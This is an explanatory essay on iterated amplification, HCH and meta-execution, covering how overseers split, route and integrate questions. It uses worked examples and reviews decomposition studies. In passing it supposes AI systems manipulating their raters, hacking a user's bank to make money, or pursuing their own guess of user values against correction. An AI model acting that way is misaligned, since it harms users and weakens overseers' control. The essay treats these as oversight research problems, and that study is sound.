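# Decomposing questions well: meta-execution and the skill of the overseer in iterated amplification

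## Amplification and the overseer's job

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks that are too hard for any one person to do, or even to judge. A person, called the overseer, splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the AI system and combines their replies. The system then trains on the combined answer, which should be a little better than the one it would have given alone, and the cycle repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method in detail and reports the first experiments with it.

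The method belongs to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways people can reliably supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

### Why use short pieces of work

A model learns from a training signal, which is a source of right answers or of scores for its attempts. The rules of Go supply a score, and people can supply labels for photographs. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models for tasks with neither kind of signal, such as setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network or designing a city's transit system. Nobody can demonstrate an ideal transit system for a model to copy, and it takes about ten years to see how each design turns out. Training on a stand-in, such as users' reported satisfaction, is risky because a system that optimizes hard enough for high ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

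Ten minutes of human judgement is much easier to learn from than a ten-year project. Researchers can record thousands of people spending ten minutes on a question and train a model to imitate them, but they can't collect thousands of ten-year projects. The hope is that thinking that would take one person ten years can be split into ten-minute pieces, and that enough copies of a model trained to do the pieces could complete the whole project.

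Ought, a non-profit that spent several years testing this idea with human participants, explains it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. The reader has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts and weigh some considerations, but probably not enough for someone who has never studied supersymmetry to answer a question about it. The reader then gets 100 assistants, each a copy of the reader who also has 15 minutes but works so fast that the answers arrive immediately. Each assistant gets 100 assistants too. The question is how much of the physics the reader could then work out.

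Short pieces also make answers easier to check. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, gives the example of choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One adviser warns that the risks of surgery outweigh the benefits, and another promises that the operation will pay for itself within ten years. A layperson can't tell which adviser is right, but can read a clinical trial and tell which of two summaries of it is accurate.

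### The loop of amplification and distillation

Call the human H and the model X. Amplification means letting H answer a question with the help of several copies of X. Distillation means training X to give, quickly and alone, the answers that this team gave slowly. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes side by side:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion Q₁. A copy of X returns an answer A₁. This happens a fixed number of times, k, after which H writes an answer A to the original question. The system stores the whole transcript: Q, Q₁, A₁, and so on up to Qₖ, Aₖ, A.
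2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict what H does: which subquestions H asks, and what H concludes from the replies.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only what a person can answer unaided. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that X answers sensibly, and X learns to answer the harder questions directly. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's work that he endorsed, compares the process to taking two steps forward and one step back, because the team of H and X is far stronger than X alone, and the newly trained X is stronger than the old one but weaker than the team.

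AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. It used its network to guide a search through possible moves, then trained the network to imitate the moves the search had found. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that 36 hours of this training produced a stronger player than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. But Go has a clear winner, so the results of games could be used to correct the program's mistakes. Iterated amplification has no such outside score. Its standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies, which reflects H's values as well as H's factual beliefs. A poor overseer therefore teaches the model poor standards, which nothing else in the loop corrects.

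The 2018 experiments showed that the loop can work when questions are split well. The model learned five toy tasks, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network, almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 outside demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of worked answers. However, a hand-written program, rather than a human, played H and split every question correctly. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the results therefore do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

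They expected the saving to carry over, reasoning that splitting a task is easier than solving it without help. That seems right for an overseer who may directly answer any question they can. It is much less clear when the aim is to write the reasoning out in small steps. A fluent reader can see at a glance that two sentences contradict each other, but might need weeks to write instructions that would let people who don't know the language detect the contradiction.

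### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

If every round of distillation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, each copy that H consults would answer exactly as H would if H also had copies to consult. Christiano named this ideal HCH in 2016, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". We can build it up in levels. At level 0 a human answers alone, at level 1 the human may consult level 0, at level 2 the human may consult level 1, and so on. HCH is the limit of this series.

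HCH doesn't give good answers automatically. If every human in the tree passes the question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. HCH needs people who answer what they can and pass down only questions that are smaller than the one they received. Even then, we can only guess how much it could do. Early readers of the proposal discussed a version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and may ask ten questions, for a total of about 1.1 billion person-days. One guess was that such a tree could start without calculus and arrive at general relativity. A sceptic objected that the one day each person has isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

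The dispute depends on whether the factored cognition hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that people can solve complex intellectual tasks by repeatedly splitting them into subtasks that are each easier than the original and that someone can complete without knowing what the original was. The last condition distinguishes this from ordinary teamwork. An engineer who designs a car's brakes knows they are for a car, but under factored cognition, someone helping with a hard physics problem may not know that it involves physics.

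### A small tree: 351 × 5019

Take the question "What is 351 × 5019?", and suppose that nobody in the tree can do more than multiply by a single digit, add a few numbers and write zeros on the end. The overseer at the top might produce this:

- What is 300 × 5019? **1,505,700**
  - What is 3 × 5019? **15,057**
- What is 50 × 5019? **250,950**
  - What is 5 × 5019? **25,095**
- What is 1 × 5019? **5,019**

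The three upper answers add up to 1,761,669, which is correct. Every question is a node of the tree, and those that somebody answers without splitting them further are its leaves.

The overseer has done three separate jobs. *Splitting* was the decision to break 351 into 300, 50 and 1. Adding 5,019 to itself repeatedly until there were 351 copies would also have given the right answer, but with far more work. Multiplying by 3, 5 and 1 and ignoring their place values would have given a wrong answer.

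*Routing* is deciding who gets each question, with how much context and how large a budget. The person who works out 3 × 5019 needs no information about 351. The question 1 × 5019 needs no helper at all, so sending it out wastes a call. Routing is harder in a large tree, and Ought (2018) suggested asking the system itself which piece of work a given participant should see next. Christiano's meta-execution extends this idea by turning the overseer's own decisions into questions.

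*Integrating* is combining the replies. Here the overseer adds three numbers and should also notice if one of them can't be right. If the second level had returned 15,057 for 300 × 5019, without the two zeros, the total would have been 271,026. An overseer who remembers that 350 × 5000 is 1,750,000 would send the question back.

Outside arithmetic, a tree of well-meaning helpers can go wrong at these jobs. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a company that wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times. Each group did what it was asked, but the subquestion was passed on without its purpose, and an overseer accepted the reply.

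### Knowledge, intelligence and skill

An overseer may bring three things to this work. *Domain knowledge* is what the person already knows about the subject, such as the cost of a kilometre of tramline. *General intelligence* is how hard a problem the person can solve in the ten minutes available, whatever the subject. *Skill* here means being good at splitting, routing and integrating.

The transit example shows how someone might decompose a question well without knowing much about its subject. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree that compares two designs. Under construction costs, the overseer asks what comparable projects cost and then how this project differs from them. Someone who has never seen a construction budget can ask both questions, and will probably get a better estimate than an engineer who trusts a first guess. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*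 (2018) makes a similar distinction. It assumes that the human can look at a piece of a task and name its smaller components, and can do very small tasks, such as saying whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. As an example of a good decomposition, it splits the job of defending a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two kinds of attack might interact. A careless overseer could easily forget the third part, and then even expert answers to the first two would not reveal an attack that combines both kinds.

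Skill at decomposing questions isn't cleanly separate from knowledge of the subject. The overseer who split 351 into hundreds, tens and units used a fact about arithmetic, and someone who had never learned that fact would have needed great ingenuity to find the split. Perhaps what looks like skill at decomposition is mostly subject knowledge.

The whole tree could be limited by its overseers' skill, intelligence or knowledge. If the limit is skill, training overseers is very valuable, and a tree of ordinary people with good habits could outdo a tree of brilliant people without them. If it is intelligence, there may be a threshold below which no arrangement of copies helps (the question of universality), and training would make the tree more efficient without extending what it can do. If it is knowledge, the tree gets stuck wherever it needs a fact that nobody in it has and nobody can look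 up. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a reason to take this last possibility seriously. According to the paper, an AI system's real advantage over its judge is more likely to be that it has learned facts about the world that people haven't than that it has more computing power, as theories of scalable oversight usually assume.

### Where the idea stands in 2026

The general approach is now part of mainstream safety planning. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on "amplified oversight", in which people reduce any question too hard to supervise to questions they hope they can supervise. The evidence is thin, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned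 Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the task whole and divides the supervision by field of expertise, so that each specialist only has to rule out wrong answers.

The most pointed doubts come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) think it unclear whether such methods would work for checking AI-generated safety research. Some subquestions, such as how much we can learn about a model's honesty from a given experiment, remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question whether this is true of safety research. They also see no good way to recombine answers that share a hidden assumption. For example, ten reassuring papers that all rest on the same theory of how models behave are much weaker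 evidence than ten independent ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test, although it reversed the usual roles. A language model, GPT-5-mini, split each question, sent people only the subquestions on which it lacked confidence, and combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on fact-finding. It didn't change on three sets of questions about deception, because the model split them badly. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subquestions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

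Accuracy fell by almost 42 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but rose by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which also demands specialist knowledge. The participants were laypeople, so missing knowledge could explain the fall, but it wouldn't explain why the two results differ. The test portion had only 122 questions across eight sets, so the figure for any single set could easily be far off.

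## How meta-execution works

In those experiments, GPT-5-mini split questions badly even though it could read each one in full. In meta-execution, a scheme Christiano devised for iterated amplification, nobody in the tree has to read the whole question. Each participant sees a few short pieces of text and decides what should happen next, and many such decisions together produce the answer. Christiano wanted to combine copies of a competent, well-meaning agent into a stronger one that has the same values and is harder to mislead.

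### Messages, pointers and four operations

Everything in the system is a message, a piece of text that may contain pointers. A pointer is a label, such as #2, that stands for another message or an agent. Someone who reads "What is the smallest element of #2?" can tell that #2 is probably a list, but not how long it is or what it contains.

The messages behind pointers can contain pointers too, so a short message can stand for a whole book by holding the first sentence and a pointer to the rest. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey of ways to organize many short pieces of human work, gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements. Without pointers, nobody could pass the list to the first worker.

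A run starts with one agent and one message, which asks what an agent in a certain state should do after receiving a certain input. Both the state and the input are behind pointers. The agent can then do four things:

- look at the message behind a pointer;
- create a new agent and get a pointer to it;
- send a message to an agent and see the reply;
- reply to whoever asked, which ends its own work.

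The first agent's reply determines what the whole system does.

Creating an agent and questioning it are separate operations, which allows follow-up questions. In basic HCH, an exchange ends after one question and one answer. In what Christiano calls *strong HCH*, people can return to an agent they have already consulted or pass a pointer to that agent to someone else. For example, one participant could ask a helper to find the best item in a list according to a third agent, and the helper could consult that agent directly.

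### Why messages never change

When an agent sorts list #2, it returns a pointer to a new, sorted list and leaves #2 unchanged. Answering a question doesn't change an agent either. If agent A answers a question, the system keeps the original A, which has no memory of the question, and adds A′, which remembers the question and the answer. Anyone with pointers to both can choose which to ask next. Programmers call this style "functional", and the scheme closely resembles the programming language Lisp.

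Christiano chose the functional design because it reduces what each participant has to know. If agents could edit lists in place, an agent would need to know who else was using a list and what they expected to find there before deleting an item, and every program has its own conventions for this. If messages never change, an agent only has to work out which reply would most help whoever asked.

This works exactly only for software, because nobody can save and restore a person's state of mind. For human participants, Ought suggests saving the written workspace instead. A different person then reads the record of what the "agent" has seen and done, and continues the work. Anything the first person thought but didn't write down is lost.

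### A run with a budget

The first agent starts with a budget, perhaps a billion operations. Looking at a message uses one operation, and so does sending one. An agent that asks a question must also give part of its budget to the helper that answers it, and the helper can return whatever it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to explain that it needs more.

Suppose the input is a request for the smallest element of the list 7, 3, 9. The messages might look like this:

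- #1: "What is the smallest element of #2?"
- #2: "The list with first element #3 and remaining elements #4"
- #3: "7"
- #4: "The list with first element #5 and remaining elements #6"
- #5: "3"
- #6: "The list whose only element is #7"
- #7: "9"

Agent A has 20 operations and starts with the message "What should an agent do after receiving #1?" The count below leaves out creating an agent, reading an incoming message and replying.

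| Agent | Action | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Looks at #1 | 1 |
| A | Looks at #2 | 2 |
| A | Asks B for the smallest element of #4, and hands over 10 operations | 3 |
| B | Looks at #4 | 4 |
| B | Looks at #6 | 5 |
| B | Asks C which of #5 and #7 is smaller, and hands over 4 | 6 |
| C | Looks at #5 and #7, replies "#5" and returns 2 | 8 |
| B | Replies "#5" and returns 5 | 8 |
| A | Asks D which of #3 and #5 is smaller, and hands over 4 | 9 |
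| D | Looks at #3 and #5, replies "#5" and returns 2 | 11 |
| A | Replies that the agent should answer with #5 | 11 |

A finishes with 9 operations left and has found the smallest number without seeing any of the numbers. Both C and D had to open #5, because D was a new agent who didn't know what C had seen.

Since #5 is only a label, the system still has to turn A's reply into an output, which it does by asking narrower questions. What string should the agent output? What is the first character of that string, and what is left without it? What is the character's code in ASCII, the standard table that assigns numbers to letters and digits? The final questions, such as whether a number is zero, have yes-or-no answers, and the system can ask again if it gets any other reply.

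The ASCII code for the character "3" is 51. One way to recover that number is to ask whether it is zero and whether it is odd, halve it and round down, and repeat. This takes 13 yes-or-no questions for a single character. The agent's new state is easier to handle because it is already a message, so the system can store it as it is.

### The extra level of indirection

Christiano describes meta-execution as a combination of functional messages, strong HCH and "a level of indirection". In *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?*, Donovan asked other readers what the indirection adds. Donovan guessed that, without it, the tree would start with the specific question somebody wants answered instead of the generic question of what the agent should do next. In the example above, A would then have started with "What is the smallest element of #2?" and saved one operation.

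In Ought's notation, M is any mechanism for dividing up work, and M(H) is that mechanism when a human, H, chooses every step. H sees a question and picks an action, such as asking a subquestion. Ought then replaces H with a substitute. Whenever a step must be chosen, the substitute hides the current situation behind a pointer, #1, and asks a second copy of the mechanism, "What should be done with #1?" Humans choose the steps in this second copy, so M(H) becomes M(M(H)).

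For example, where M would have shown H a request that begins "Read this book", H instead gets a pointer to a question. The question's first word is behind a second pointer, and the letter R is behind a third. H can look at some of these pieces or pass them on to others unopened, and may never see the request itself.

The extra level can greatly increase the number of operations, because every step in the outer tree now needs its own tree. If choosing each of the 11 operations in the example took another 11 operations, the total would rise from 11 to 132.

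Donovan also asked whether the tree and its pointers mainly make the system more capable, while indirection mainly makes it more secure. That seems roughly right, since pointers let the tree handle a huge list, but without indirection the person at the root still reads whatever question arrives.

### What a narrow view is meant to buy

One benefit is that the system can reuse people's choices. Suppose the next list is 8, 2, 5. A and B can take the same seven steps as before, since neither of them saw a number. If the system has stored those steps, it needs people only for the two comparisons. Ought calls this caching and points out that it is especially powerful with pointers, because when H chooses an action without opening a pointer, the same choice is valid whatever is behind it.

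Christiano cared more about security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he explains why a narrow view might protect the overseer from an attack, which he defines as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. For instance, a clever argument might convince him to sabotage a project. Adding copies of him can correct random lapses, but it wouldn't help here, because every copy would share the weakness and be convinced too.

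His solution is to show each copy only questions that are too simple to contain an attack. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack, and let k₀ be the complexity at which questions become too simple to split further. Suppose k₀ is lower than kₐ, and people can always split a question above k₀ into strictly simpler ones. Then the group can handle a dangerous question without any member seeing anything as complex as an attack.

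This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person making up questions at random. Half of the time, the person first makes up a question and then picks one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. The complexity of a question Q is −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with Q, so a question the person would hardly ever think of counts as complex.

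Subquestions that arise in many different contexts therefore count as simple. "When did #1 happen?" could be part of working out whether #1 helped cause the Great Depression, or whether #1 was a result of the Spanish flu. If every question has N subquestions, then µ(Q′) is at least the sum of µ(Q) over all the questions Q that lead to Q′, divided by 2N. So Q′ is simpler than its parent question if the parent contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32. Someone who sees only the subquestion should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent, so the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information.

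Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one. He also had to guess how many questions a person could safely face. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not contain an attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year and need 50 years to reach 10⁸. But one attempt can generate many questions, and he suspected people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He therefore thought a dedicated team could test for attacks at the 10⁸ level.

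All of this is based on intuition rather than measurement. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution alone couldn't provide the security he wanted, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

### The translator who can't explain

The narrow view also keeps people from using some of what they know. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and a frequent critic of the proposal, gave translation as an example. An experienced translator can read a French sentence and produce a good English one, but mostly can't say how. The translator can apply this knowledge only when looking at the whole sentence. If ten translators each see two words of it, they can't use most of what they know about translation.

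In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes to keep splitting anyway and accept worse translations. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent may know no French and have nothing better to suggest than using a dictionary. He calls this an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion or so most common queries. He thinks this may be acceptable if enough copies of the impoverished overseer, suitably organized, could still become arbitrarily smart. They could then learn French from dictionaries, texts and human experts, and store what they learned in the system's state. Consulting outside experts brings back some of the risk, but keeps it separate from the problem of training the agent.

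Dai could think of only one way for such a system to match a modern machine translator. People would have to reproduce the translator's neural network by hand, each acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring what they knew about the meanings of words. Ought notes that pointers and subquestions are enough to carry out any computation, for instance if each person makes a single move of a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. Dai's approach would therefore work in principle, but the system would gain nothing from having people in it.

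Christiano thought people could do better by first working out what a sentence means and then expressing that meaning in the other language. Dai tested him with an English sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano proposed trying every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, the overseer would ask what each half could mean, and then which combinations of meanings were plausible. Further down the tree of questions, other copies of the overseer would ask whether a phrase was an idiom, or look for similar phrases in a large database.

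This procedure could find the most obvious reading. The sentence also has a looser reading, that such children *tended* not to sit still. Christiano wasn't sure the tree could find this reading without a very large database search or a deliberate search through nearby meanings. He also noted that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow.

Dai also argued that the procedure replaces a translator's instincts with explicit linguistics, which may be harder for machines to learn than translation. An amplified system could then translate less well than an ordinary one trained on pairs of sentences. Christiano agreed that this is a general limitation of iterated amplification.

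Christiano was more confident about recognizing images. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and that an ear is pointed because two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The argument continues until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to see. He believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree of overseers could follow the same steps in the opposite direction to classify the picture.

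Dai replied that this works only when people can state the difference between two categories. People can often tell two similar faces apart in photographs without being able to say what differs. Three informal rounds don't show whether a tree could do that. Dai's objection seems to me the stronger argument.

Dai thought that the same loss would affect the system's willingness to help. Working out what a user means, and how to keep that user in control, also depends on knowledge that people can't fully put into words. An overseer who learned these things in small pieces might take every request too literally. For example, an AI system asked to make money might hack into the user's own bank, unaware that the user would object. Christiano regarded this as an easily avoided failure of competence rather than a sign that the system had stopped trying to help. Dai later added a note that the two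 had been using "corrigibility" differently. The argument and the discussion around it still won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of Christiano's approach.

### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, noticed that people discussing the proposal often had different overseers in mind. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as possible, and takes requests in ordinary language. A *low-bandwidth* overseer sees only messages from a fixed, finite set, and passes everything else on without reading it. Saunders calculated that one of Christiano's figures for the size of this set, 10⁸ messages, is only enough to cover every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and that another, 10³⁰, is only enough for phrases of about seven words.

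Because the set of messages is finite, someone could in principle record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts a lookup table could do a task, however many times the system consulted it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

High-bandwidth oversight preserves more of what people know, and researchers can try some version of it now. But a single corrupted overseer can corrupt others, and a larger tree has more chances for this to happen. Low-bandwidth oversight is meant to prevent that, but people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI system then learns from that reasoning. Saunders believed that Christiano had the low-bandwidth version in mind, and became more nervous about the whole approach as a result.

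The distinction affects what experiments can show. If people with 15 minutes each can't solve a problem by splitting it up, people who see only a few words at a time won't either. If the people with 15 minutes succeed, the low-bandwidth version could still fail, unless somebody can split each 15-minute task into much smaller ones.

### What the operator has to know

To run the example above, A needed to know that the smallest element of a list is the smaller of its first element and the smallest element of the rest. Anyone who sees the list 7, 3, 9 can pick out 3 directly, but this procedure also works for someone who can't see the numbers. A translator in the same position would need a procedure for detecting idioms, and a person who recognizes faces would need one for comparing them. The tree doesn't include expertise that nobody can write down as a procedure of this kind.

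Even an overseer with good intentions can decompose a question badly. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of an overseer who asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Together, these harmless-looking questions produce a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values, even where the estimate is wrong and the user would want to correct it. In a later discussion, Christiano suggested asking what to do *given that* this is the best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. A sensible and kind overseer might not notice the difference, and Christiano thought that people would need a better theory of such failures before they could avoid them reliably.

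How much each overseer has to know depends on whether researchers can find what Christiano calls a "core" for reasoning, a small set of simple questions and responses from which a large enough tree could build everything else. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that amplification, if it works, will use an explicit core that people understand. With such a core, researchers could write most of the procedure once, and individual overseers would mainly have to follow it. Otherwise, the system would learn a messier core from what human overseers do, and would depend much more on how well they split questions.

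## Choosing how to split a question

An overseer can put a proposed split through four tests before anyone starts work on the parts:

- The parts together cover the whole question.
- Each part is easier than the question it came from.
- Someone can answer each part without seeing the others.
- A rule chosen in advance turns the replies into an answer.

The transit tree that Christiano and colleagues drew up shows how easily a split can leave out part of its question. To compare the total cost of two designs, the overseer asks about construction, maintenance, non-financial effects such as disruption, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. An overseer who forgot maintenance would favour the design that is cheaper to build, however much it costs to run. Parts can also overlap. Cost appears again under usefulness, where it presumably means what riders pay. If fares repay the construction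 loan, an overseer who adds up both branches counts the same money twice.

A part that isn't easier than its parent is often the same question in other words. "Which design is better?" might become "Which design would an ideal planner choose?", which is no easier to answer. Christiano and colleagues deliberately broke the rule that parts should be easier in one of their toy tasks. To find the first stop on the shortest route between two points, their program asked the model that same question, then either asked it again or picked a neighbouring point at random, and kept the better candidate. A tree of people who did this would never finish, because each would pass the same question on. But a model that trains on the better of two candidates can improve each time, so the rule is stricter for people than for a model in training.

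Suppose a tram line will open on time only if the council approves the money and the planning office grants a permit. Two helpers, working separately, each estimate one of these chances at 50 percent, and the overseer multiplies them to get 25 percent. But if the planning office always grants the permit when the council approves the money, the two events aren't independent and the true figure is 50 percent. The overseer can repair the split by asking how likely the permit is *if* the council approves the money.

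The replies "A is more useful" and "B is cheaper" don't settle which design to build, because nobody decided beforehand how much usefulness is worth how much money. An overseer who starts with the rule for combining the answers will notice this gap, and might ask what the city would pay to save each rider a minute. Christiano and colleagues accept that combining the answers in their tree takes such value judgements. For the method as a whole, they require only that the answers help at all. If ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one, the model still has something to learn from. But a split can leave people further from the truth than their first guess was.

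### Common patterns

**By quantity.** When the answer is a number, the overseer can write it as a sum, product or ratio of other numbers. One of Ought's practice questions was how much all the world's beards weigh, which is the number of bearded people times the average weight of a beard. The overseer then combines the answers to the subquestions by doing the arithmetic.

**By case.** Another toy task used a table that assigned −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. A typical question asked for the sum over all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit. The program replaced the first star with 0 and then with 1, made each case a subquestion, and added the two answers. Repeating this for all four stars covers each of the 16 matching strings exactly once. Real questions rarely divide into cases this cleanly. In the transit tree, one subquestion is which routes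 or groups of users each design would serve badly, and an overseer who has never thought about night-shift workers will leave them out without noticing.

**By step.** If a rule sends each of 64 items to a new position, someone might ask where an item will be after 12 moves. The program asked where it would be after six moves, then where an item starting from that position would be after six more. The helper who takes the second half has to wait for the first answer, but needs to know only the item's position at that point. The size of the steps also matters. Repeated halving gets from 63 moves to a single move in five rounds, whereas removing one move at a time takes 62.

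Even with halving, people who carried out the whole tree by hand would save no work, since they would still make all 63 moves. Distillation saves work because a model that has learned to answer questions about six moves no longer needs to split them.

**By evidence for and against.** Ought ran experiments in which a judge chose between two experts' answers about a text the judge couldn't read in full, such as a music review. Erol Can Akbaba's strategy was to break each answer into separate claims, ask for evidence for each, and have the experts argue about whose evidence was better. This suits questions that no formula can answer. Its weak point is combining the evidence into a decision, because three quotations in favour don't automatically outweigh two against.

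**By procedure.** In Ought's experiments, a judge chose between answers from two experts, one of whom was trying to mislead the judge. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always begin by asking the experts for a method of choosing between their answers, and then follow it. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't know how to compare transit designs could ask how planners do it, and might learn to estimate everyone's total travel time under each design. The overseer still has to recognize a bad procedure, and Ought thought that none of the strategies it had seen was sufficient by itself.

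### How many cells are in a very small frog?

Ought's estimation questions included "How many cells are in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog?" The recorded split has two parts, A1 and A2:

- A1: the volume of the frog
- A2: the volume of one of its cells
- Answer: A1 / A2

The frog was the smallest known vertebrate when Rittmeyer, Allison and colleagues described it in *Ecological Guild Evolution and the Discovery of the World's Smallest Vertebrate* (2012). Their seven specimens, all male, averaged 7.7 mm in body length and had heads about 2.83 mm wide. If we ignore the legs and treat the body as an ellipsoid as wide and deep as the head, A1 is π/6 × 7.7 × 2.83 × 2.83, or about 32 mm³.

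For A2 we can use the cell volume of another species. *Measurements of three-dimensional refractive index tomography and membrane deformability of live erythrocytes* gives an average volume of 1,737 cubic micrometres for 128 red blood cells from six pond frogs. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so the answer is 32.3 billion divided by 1,737, or roughly 19 million cells.

This figure is rough, because red blood cells may not be typical of the whole body and some of the frog is fluid and bone rather than cells. But the errors stay in proportion, so if the average cell is half as big, the answer doubles. Splitting the question doesn't supply missing knowledge. The same paper gives the volume of a human red blood cell as 90.5 cubic micrometres, and an overseer who didn't know that frogs' are unusually large might use the human figure and get 357 million cells, 19 times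 as many.

A split that looks simpler is to ask how long the frog and a cell are, divide, and cube the result. *Hematology of Wild Caught Dubois's Tree Frog Polypedates teraiensis* gives the red cells of males as 16.87 micrometres long and 8.95 wide. The frog is then 456 cells long, and 456 cubed is about 95 million. If the helper reports the cell's width instead, the frog is 860 cells long and the answer is 637 million. Cubing turns a difference of less than a factor of two between the replies into a difference of almost a factor of seven between the answers.

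| Error in the cell's length | Error in the number of cells |
|---|---|
| 10% too short | 37% too many |
| 20% too short | 95% too many |
| Half the true length | 8 times too many |

If someone estimates length, width and depth separately, the errors may partly cancel, whereas cubing a single length repeats the same error three times. Cubing also fails to cover the question because it leaves out the shape of the frog or the cell, and both are much longer than they are wide.

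### When splitting improves people's estimates

Researchers have tested splitting by quantity since the 1970s. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 people either a question or a version of it already split into parts. People given the split version made better judgements, especially on questions they knew little about.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that the benefit is limited to numbers that are both very large and unfamiliar, because people have little feel for them. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted a figure of 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the misprint without questioning it.

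The researchers recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to answer directly or to estimate parts that the researchers had chosen. The table gives the average error ratio for each question, which is how many times too high or too low the answers were. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer of double or half the true value scores 2.

| Question (for the US unless stated) | True answer | Direct | Split |
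|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
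| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large numbers, although the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough that they could be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on large numbers as about 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large.

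Splitting usually made estimates of the smaller numbers less accurate. It made the estimate for the Argentine question almost ten times worse. People disagreed about each part as widely as they did about the total, so multiplying the parts added to the uncertainty. One of the parts was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of nearly two. Errors in the same direction compound when parts are multiplied, so two parts that are each 20 percent too high make the answer 44 percent too high.

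Splitting also didn't produce more answers that were nearly right. Across all ten questions, 9.0 percent of the split estimates and 10.9 percent of the direct ones fell within 10 percent of the truth. Splitting helped by avoiding very large errors. People who worked through the parts were somewhat less confident than those who estimated directly. They were still far too confident, expecting about a third of their answers to fall within 10 percent of the truth.

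MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial run, in which about 20 people first estimate the whole quantity. If their higher guesses have seven or more digits, the next step is to compare how widely people disagree about the whole, about each part and about the recombined answer, and to split the question only if splitting narrows the disagreement. An overseer with many copies of a model could run this test on every question with little effort. The test would still miss some errors, because copies of one model may all agree on the same wrong number.

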